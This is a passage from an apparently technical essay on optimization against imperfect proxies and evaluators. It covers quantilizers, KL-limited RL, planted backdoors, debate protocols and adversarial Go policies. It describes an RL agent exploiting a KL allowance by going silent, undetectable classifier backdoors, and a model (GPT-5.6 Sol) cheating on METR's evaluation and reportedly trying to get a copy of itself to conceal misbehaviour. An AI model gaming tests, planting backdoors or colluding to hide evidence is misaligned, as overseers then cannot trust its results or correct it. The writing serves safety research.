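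According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit cost in this way. If a policy took some action more often than p(a)/q, an adversary could attach the entire cost to that action, and the policy's expected cost would exceed 1/q times the base cost. A policy with the guarantee must therefore keep the probability of every action at or below p(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within those limits by taking the best-scoring action as often as its limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

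In this argument, the agent picks a policy and an adversary then picks the costs, subject to a limit on their average under the base distribution. A Bayesian would instead assign probabilities to where the costs lie. If she thought disasters were unrelated to the proxy score, she would take the top-scoring action and accept a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. The quantilizer's caution is worthwhile when disasters are concentrated among the high-scoring actions, as they may be when a search can exploit errors in the proxy.

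### How small to make q

Suppose that base actions have proxy scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One in a million is a disaster that costs 1,000, and otherwise the proxy is exact. The guaranteed true value is the average score minus the largest possible expected cost:

| q | Average proxy score | Highest possible disaster rate | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
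| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.57 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.37 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 1 in 100 | −6.04 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | certain | −995 |

The guarantee is highest, at about 2.72, when q is roughly 0.003. An agent that sees only the proxy can't find this point, because its average proxy score keeps rising as q falls. Demski and Garrabrant compare choosing the risk level to turning a knob that seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

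They also ask where trusted distributions would come from. Even a small error in judging a distribution's safety matters. If the base disaster rate in the example is really one in 100,000, the guarantee at a q of 0.003 drops from 2.72 to slightly below zero. A sample of 10,000 base actions would probably not reveal the difference, since even at the higher rate it has a 90% chance of containing no disasters.

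The limit on harmful actions applies equally to brilliant ones. If a person would find a new cure only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would find it at most once in a million. But the limit also covers indirect routes to harm. An agent told only to reach some minimum score might build a maximizer to reach it, but a quantilizer will rarely do this if that action is very rare in the base distribution.

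### Choosing more than once

The bound applies to a single choice. If each choice has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, an agent that makes a thousand independent choices has a 63% chance of causing at least one, compared with 0.1% for the base distribution.

Repeated choices can be much worse if the harm depends on their combination. Suppose an agent enters six digits into a keypad, and one six-digit code sets off a disaster. If the base distribution is uniformly random, an agent that samples from it has a one in a million chance of entering that code. If the agent instead quantilizes each digit separately with q = 0.1, it always enters the highest-scoring digit. Each digit is then at most ten times as likely as before, but the whole sequence can be a million times as likely, so the agent could enter the disastrous code every time.

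If the agent instead quantilizes whole sequences with the same q, its chance of entering the code is at most one in 100,000. But the limit on how much the agent can raise probabilities then applies to the sequence as a whole. Over a thousand steps, a q of 0.001 lets it make each step only about 0.7% more likely, on average, than under the base distribution.

In some problems, the agent can choose once and keep to that choice. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In the simplest version, the agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with a high observed reward, and stays there. If 100 states meet that standard and five of them are corrupt, the agent has a 5% chance of picking a corrupt one. A maximizer would go to a corrupt state whenever that state had the highest observed reward.

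### When the proxy can also be too low

The bound fails if the hidden part of an action's value can be positive. Suppose the proxy underrates 99% of base actions by 1 and overrates the other 1% by 99. These errors average to zero, so the base distribution has no hidden cost on average. But if the overrated actions also have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose only from those, and every action it takes will be worth 99 less than its score. MIRI mentions a similar weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

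Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out the general case. If the proxy can underrate an action by at most c, and the base distribution's average hidden loss is at most k, then

average true value ≥ average proxy score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

In the example, k is 0 and c is 1, so the last term is 99. If the proxy can underrate an action without limit, only copying the base distribution exactly has any guarantee.

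Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the base distribution. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but the proxy measured how far right the car was. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, and the proxy measured how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which the player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, an agent trained to maximize the proxy exploited it and did badly by the true measure.

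The quantilizers did better than this agent every time, but they rarely improved on imitating the recordings. Only the strictest quantilizer in the hopping task (q = 0.01) clearly beat imitation, and in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave them a guarantee only in pinball, and that guarantee assumes exact access to the base distribution. Carey's quantilizers had to learn from a few hundred or a few thousand recordings.

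Partly because of such difficulties, LessWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. However, best-of-n sampling is easy to build and has a similar bound, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution.

### Limiting the average instead of each action

Chatbot developers more often limit the KL divergence between the new policy and a trusted one. A quantilizer's divergence from its base distribution is log(1/q), or 6.9 nats when q is 0.001. But KL divergence is an average, so another policy with the same divergence may be much more dangerous. If the base distribution causes disaster one time in a million, a policy within 6.9 nats of it can cause disaster about 55% of the time. Even a limit of one nat allows a rate of nearly 10%.

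A KL limit rules out any action that the trusted policy never takes, because taking it would make the divergence infinite. However, developers can't calculate the probability that a real person would do something, so they use a model trained to imitate people as the trusted policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the protection is then unreliable, especially if the imitator is a good Bayesian.

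Suppose a person never deletes files without asking, but an imitator trained on limited data assigns a 1% probability to deleting them without asking. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. Training makes the imitator assign high probability to what the person does, but can leave some probability on actions the person would never take.

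### Why a Bayesian imitator leaves room for the optimizer

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized Bayesian method whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that make predictions. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its prior probability. An imitator uses this method to predict how trusted people would act, based on their past actions, and an agent seeks reward while staying close to those predictions.

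The theorem states that after an unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the highest reward possible under the imitator's model of the world, while its total divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed number of bits. That number is the length of the code needed to recognize the event, compute the reward and specify a target for the search, plus a small constant. It does not depend on how long the agent acts or how safely the people behaved.

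The proof pairs every program in the imitator's mixture with a modified version that makes the same predictions until the new event and then predicts reward-seeking actions. If the modification takes 20 bits of code, the modified program has at least about a millionth of the original's prior weight. Past data cannot have changed this ratio, because the two programs have made identical predictions so far. The imitator must therefore give every sequence of reward-seeking actions at least about a millionth of the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. This limits the total divergence to 20 bits, or about 14 nats, for the rest of the agent's existence. The property of mixtures that keeps a forecaster's regret small therefore also lets the optimizer depart from human behaviour with only a small divergence.

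More training data helps only by making new events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. Reaching a future time is itself a new event, and some future times have very short descriptions. An agent could imitate people until such a time, using none of its KL allowance, and then switch to different behavior.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and how much the theorem matters for real systems depends on the length of the extra code. If that code took thousands of bits, a limit of a few dozen nats could still restrain the agent. Cohen and colleagues point out that adding up rewards takes very little code. They are less definite about the code for the target, which depends on the probability of the agent's whole history, and they acknowledge that a simpler target may mean less reward. The theorem shows only that a high-reward policy is available,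 and whether that policy is harmful depends on the reward.

Switching to total variation distance would be worse. With a limit of 1%, an agent could move 1% of its probability from ordinary actions to whichever action had the highest expected reward, even one the trusted person would never take. This problem would remain even if the imitation were perfect.

### A teacher who says nothing

To look for the same effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the imitator. Another model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), over which the agent had a total KL allowance of 10 or 20 nats.

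With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the rating model scored each empty reply as neutral (0.5). The agent also removed blank lines to fit more of these replies into each conversation. It used most of its allowance on the first few silences, because once the pattern was established, Mixtral itself predicted it would continue. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same thing with moderate success.

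GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%. The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the allowance, which halved the average divergence per token. Silence still became more common with 20 nats and stayed about as common with 10. They therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence over a conversation rather than the amount per token.

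With a KL divergence of 10 nats from the imitator, a policy can always do something that the imitator does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly responds to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the imitator's. They could not measure this directly, and Mixtral does not do explicit Bayesian inference. The experiment also did not test whether reward-seeking behaviour is simple *because* it seeks reward, since silence would be a simple pattern under any reward. It does show that an agent can push a predictive model into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, with only a small KL divergence from that model.

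### Asking for help instead

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a list of plausible theories about the person, chosen by the same rule as the list in Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any theory on the list assigns to it. Suppose one theory assigns 30% to the person turning left and 70% to turning right, while another assigns 50% to each. The imitator then turns left 30% of the time, turns right 50% of the time, and asks a person for help the remaining 20%.

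If the true theory is on the list, no action is more probable under this imitator than under the real person, so anything the person would never do has probability zero under the imitator. A KL limit relative to the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. As with the guardrail, the true theory stays on the list with high probability if it has a positive prior and the list is long enough.

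The agent may have to ask for help often at first, though an earlier result shows that the probability of asking eventually falls towards zero. It would also give up any superhuman strategy that requires actions people never take. The most serious obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but where a catastrophe is possible, they would want a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. An ensemble whose members share a mistake would not meet that condition.

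## When the optimizer has more computing power than the evaluator

A model of the selector, like the pessimistic imitator, may be too hard to compute. If the selector is a powerful search, the *evaluator*, who judges the options it returns, has to predict what the search will find. An evaluator with much less computing power than the optimizer may be unable to do this even if she knows exactly how the search works.

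### One option in a million

Suppose one option in a million is worthless but gets a high rating from the evaluator. If she tests 10,000 options at random, she has about a 1% chance of finding one of these. An optimizer that searches 100 million options will find about 100.

She would need billions of random tests to rule this out. If n tests find no failures, she can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For the optimizer to have at most a 5% chance of finding a bad option, the rate must be below one in two billion. Establishing that takes six billion tests without a failure, 60 times the number of options the optimizer searches.

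A Bayesian evaluator can account for the optimizer's search in her beliefs without being able to identify the bad options. Suppose she knows that 100 of the 100 million options fool her, that another 100 are excellent, and that she rates all 200 equally highly. If the optimizer returns one of the 200 at random, she should give it a 50% chance of being excellent. If the optimizer is hostile and can tell the two groups apart, it will return an option that fools her, so she should put that chance at zero. Her beliefs are right on average in both cases, but she still can't pick out the excellent options. Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) faces a similar difficulty, because the defender has to simulate the attacker's search for the best attack.

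### Missing information and missing computation

Someone may know a computer's program and still be unsure of its output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) distinguishes two reasons for this. She may lack information that she can't get by thinking, such as the result of a coin toss she did not see. Or she may lack only computation, as when the output depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd.

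Bayes' rule deals with missing information, but standard probability theory can't represent uncertainty that comes from missing computation. The theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so an ideal Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

A *pseudorandom generator* shows how much difference computing power can make. It is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe such programs exist, but nobody has proved it. Suppose the seed has 128 bits, and a Bayesian with unlimited computing power thinks a string is equally likely to come from the generator or from coin tosses. Coin tosses produce any given 148-bit string with probability 2⁻¹⁴⁸,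 while the generator produces the string for any given seed with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. After seeing 148 bits that match a seed, she puts the odds at about a million to one in favour of the generator and can predict every later bit.

A computer that tried a trillion seeds per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. A forecaster with realistic computing power therefore gives each bit a probability of one half of being 1, although the bits she has already seen determine the rest. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) discusses measures of information that depend on the observer's computing power. By such a measure, a million bits from the generator contain about a million bits of randomness for her, but only about 128 for an observer with unlimited computing power.

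The guarantee for mixture predictors holds here too. A mixture with one forecaster for every seed would lose at most 128 bits on the generator's output, however long the output is. But she can't use this guarantee, because nobody could compute the mixture's predictions. The forecaster who always answers one half loses one bit per prediction, and an opponent who knows the seed can win every even-odds bet against her. Her record would still look well calibrated, because about half of the output bits are ones.

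A generator could also determine which options are bad. Suppose it computes 20 bits from each option's number and a secret seed, and an option is bad when all 20 are zero. About one option in a million is then bad. The evaluator couldn't predict which ones even after seeing many examples, but a selector who had the seed could find them easily.

Inference can also be intractable without any secret. A *Bayesian network* describes how each of many variables depends on a few others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard in general, and *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (2012) reports that Dagum and Luby proved the same for approximate inference. Inference is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle, with one variable that is true only if all the puzzle's conditions hold. That variable has a probability above zero only if the puzzle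 has a solution, so computing the probability would reveal whether a solution exists. These results concern the worst case. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that inference is faster for certain classes of network, but an adversary may be able to steer the evaluator towards the hard ones.

### Flaws that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company can deliver a program that performs as well as an honest one on the bank's tests, but keep a secret key that lets it control the decision on any application by changing the application slightly. They proved that no efficient test can detect some backdoors of this kind.

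Their most general result applies to any classifier, as long as the bank can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the flawed program and the original differ. The proof assumes nobody can efficiently forge digital signatures. For a few simple learning methods, they proved the flaw stays hidden even if the bank can inspect the whole program and its training data. This stronger result assumes certain other mathematical problems, including some about high-dimensional lattices, can't be solved efficiently.

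For the bank, the test results are practically as likely from a flawed program as from one trained honestly, so, like the five working batteries that the seller picked, they shouldn't change its beliefs about a hidden flaw. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source has to accept the risk. Their results also imply that if some training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, and a trainer could plant an undetectable flaw in them, no efficient test could distinguish a robust classifier from one whose output could be changed by slightly altering any input.

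These theorems concern flaws that someone plants on purpose. They don't imply that ordinary training creates such flaws, and an efficient search couldn't find them without the key. An optimizer with no secret information is a threat when it has enough computing power to find a flaw and the evaluator doesn't. If finding the flaw takes 10¹⁵ steps, an evaluator limited to 10¹² steps will probably miss it, but an optimizer that can run 10¹⁶ will find it.

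The bank may be able to neutralize a flaw that it can't detect. It could require proof that the company followed an agreed training procedure with properly random starting values, although this is much harder if the bank also relies on the company to design the procedure. It could also add random noise to every application before classifying it. This works only if the bank knows roughly how much the company would change an application, and too much noise would make the classifier useless. Training the classifier a little further may not help, because some planted flaws survive it.

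### An honest speaker who is hard to interpret

When coarsening at random (CAR) fails, a listener has to update on the fact that someone chose to make a statement, as the receiver in a disclosure game does. Demski argued in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that this can be impossible to compute. His argument applies even if the speaker never lies and the listener can predict each next statement. It shows that she can't meet all of these conditions:

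- She gives some probability to every sequence of statements that a computer program could produce.
- She believes that the speaker is honest, so if he claims X, she is certain of X.
- Her probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- A computer program can calculate her beliefs.

Suppose the speaker recites theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and would eventually reach every theorem. By the condition on sequences, the listener gives some probability to the hypothesis that he will recite them all, and after enough theorems that probability can rise above 50%. She then gives each theorem a more than 50% chance of being recited eventually. Since she believes whatever he says, she must already give every theorem a probability above 50%, including those he hasn't reached, and its negation a probability below 50%.

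A program that calculated her beliefs could therefore separate the statements that the axioms prove from those they disprove. Logicians have shown that no program can do this for every such statement. The listener may find it easy to predict the next statement, but she can't work out everything the whole future sequence implies.

She can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the conditions. If she excludes speakers who recite theorems, for example, she loses realizability whenever she meets one. Demski suggests using hypotheses that make predictions about only some matters. His argument is a proof sketch about what a program can compute at all, so it doesn't establish how large a sensible approximation's errors would be.

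### Beliefs that no fast trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* describes how a reasoner with limited computing power could assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 30% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible profits are not. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no polynomial-time trader can exploit. Roughly, no trader with an efficient strategy can keep making money from the reasoner's mistakes.

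For example, about one digit of π in ten is a 7. If the reasoner kept pricing claims that a distant digit is a 7 at 20 cents, a trader could sell a share in each one and earn about ten cents per share on average. The price has to approach ten cents to prevent unlimited profits, even though the reasoner can't yet calculate the digits.

A traditional argument for Bayesian probability holds that a rational person's beliefs should not allow anyone to construct a set of bets she is certain to lose. A logical inductor meets a weaker requirement, since it needs to resist only the bets that an efficient program can find. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that achieves this by simulating a growing list of traders and setting prices at which their combined trades can't make much money. They also proved that its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit.

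The guarantee is weak at any particular time. It rules out unlimited profits, but a trader may earn any finite amount before the prices improve. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) states that logical inductors can learn from observations in a very general way, given enough time. Suppose the market prices the bits of a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed. A trader with the seed built in needs little computing power, so the logical inductor must eventually learn to predict the bits. But the algorithm might have to consider an astronomical number of traders before reaching this one, which would keep profiting until then.

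*Logical Induction* describes its algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. The algorithm uses resources inefficiently, and the known bounds on how long it takes to learn are poor. It also doesn't make decisions, even about which questions to work on.

### Two strong opponents and a weaker judge

A human evaluator may not need to match the optimizer's computing power if another strong system can challenge the optimizer. In *debate*, two AI systems argue about an answer, splitting the dispute into smaller questions until a human judge can settle one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program change too complex for the judge to review. One system writes the change and the other looks for faults. After several exchanges, they may disagree only about which version of a software library is in use,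 which the judge can check.

A dishonest debater can defeat simple versions of debate by hiding a false step among many others. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims about the ranges is false, but the honest one can't tell which, so it will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

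Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the roles to prevent this. A *prover* divides its argument into subclaims, and an *estimator* only has to state how probable each one is. The prover then picks one subclaim to debate further. It can gain from an error in the estimator's probabilities only if it can tell which way the error goes. At the last level, the judge's answer replaces the estimator's probabilities.

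Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither system has any idea which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimator's probability is wrong by only 0.1, so the prover gains little. If the prover hides the false step the same way at the next level, the typical error falls to 0.01.

The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover can secure a positive payoff against any estimator if it can answer all of its own subclaims and its argument is *stable*. Second, for every dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average payoff low with only a limited multiple of the prover's computing power. The second part holds even if the prover's argument is unstable and its subclaims are too hard for either system.

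An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. About 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to change the majority, so if each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority changes is at most about 4%. Here ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to certain failure. The protocol rejects even correct arguments if they are too unstable, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. The July 2026 version corrects an earlier preprint's definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem.

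The estimator can still need a very large amount of computation. The amount grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim per level and in proportion to 1/η², where η is the extra payoff that a dishonest prover might still obtain. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, an honest prover is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/4,096. Keeping η below that makes the 1/η² factor at least about 17 million.

The guarantee against dishonesty also holds only on average over questions. A prover that deceives the estimator on one question in a million hardly changes its average payoff, but a search for harmful proposals might find that question. The theorem further assumes that the judge answers the final questions correctly.

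### Adversaries against superhuman Go programs

Experiments with the board game Go provide evidence about how far computing power protects an evaluator. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, estimates its chance of winning from each position and searches ahead before it moves. It is a highly capable evaluator, though not an explicitly Bayesian one, and it learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo and gave it unlimited queries to that copy's network.

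The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Human amateurs could beat the adversary. It won by leading KataGo into positions involving a circular group of stones, which KataGo misjudged. When KataGo searched more, examining ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of games.

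*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences, each against newly trained adversaries. In the first, KataGo's developers had added examples of the attack to its training. In the second, Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. In the third, they built a program with a different kind of neural network.

| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Games won by a new adversary |
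|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on examples of the attack, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with further examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

All but the first of these adversaries exploited circular groups again, although human players can easily learn to defend against such attacks. The results at 512 and 65,536 steps for the nine-round version come from different adversaries. The adversary that won 81% of games was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program, but it won only 4% when that program could take 4,096 steps per move.

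The defences did work against the attacks used in training. After each round, the program beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games if it could search enough. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a Go program might become fully robust if researchers could generate a large and varied enough set of attacks. They also suggest defences that update the program while an adversary is trying to exploit it.

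The adversaries used less computing power than the programs they beat, so an evaluator is not guaranteed to be safe even if it has more computing power than the optimizer. The adversary only had to find one kind of position that KataGo misjudged, while KataGo had to play well in every position that might arise and could not change in response.

### Measuring a model that cheats

An evaluator may detect that an optimizer has exploited its test and still not know how to correct the result. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the time skilled people need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and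 a day.

The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task did not allow. METR counts both as cheating, and it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| How METR scores cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
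| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. But any cheating that METR missed counted as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model.

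METR instead relied partly on evidence from outside the test. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that it did not change its conclusions in response.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was obvious enough to detect. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. The model had already shown considerable awareness of being tested, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A lower rate of detected cheating would be good evidence of honesty only if METR had reason to think it would still catch a dishonest model.
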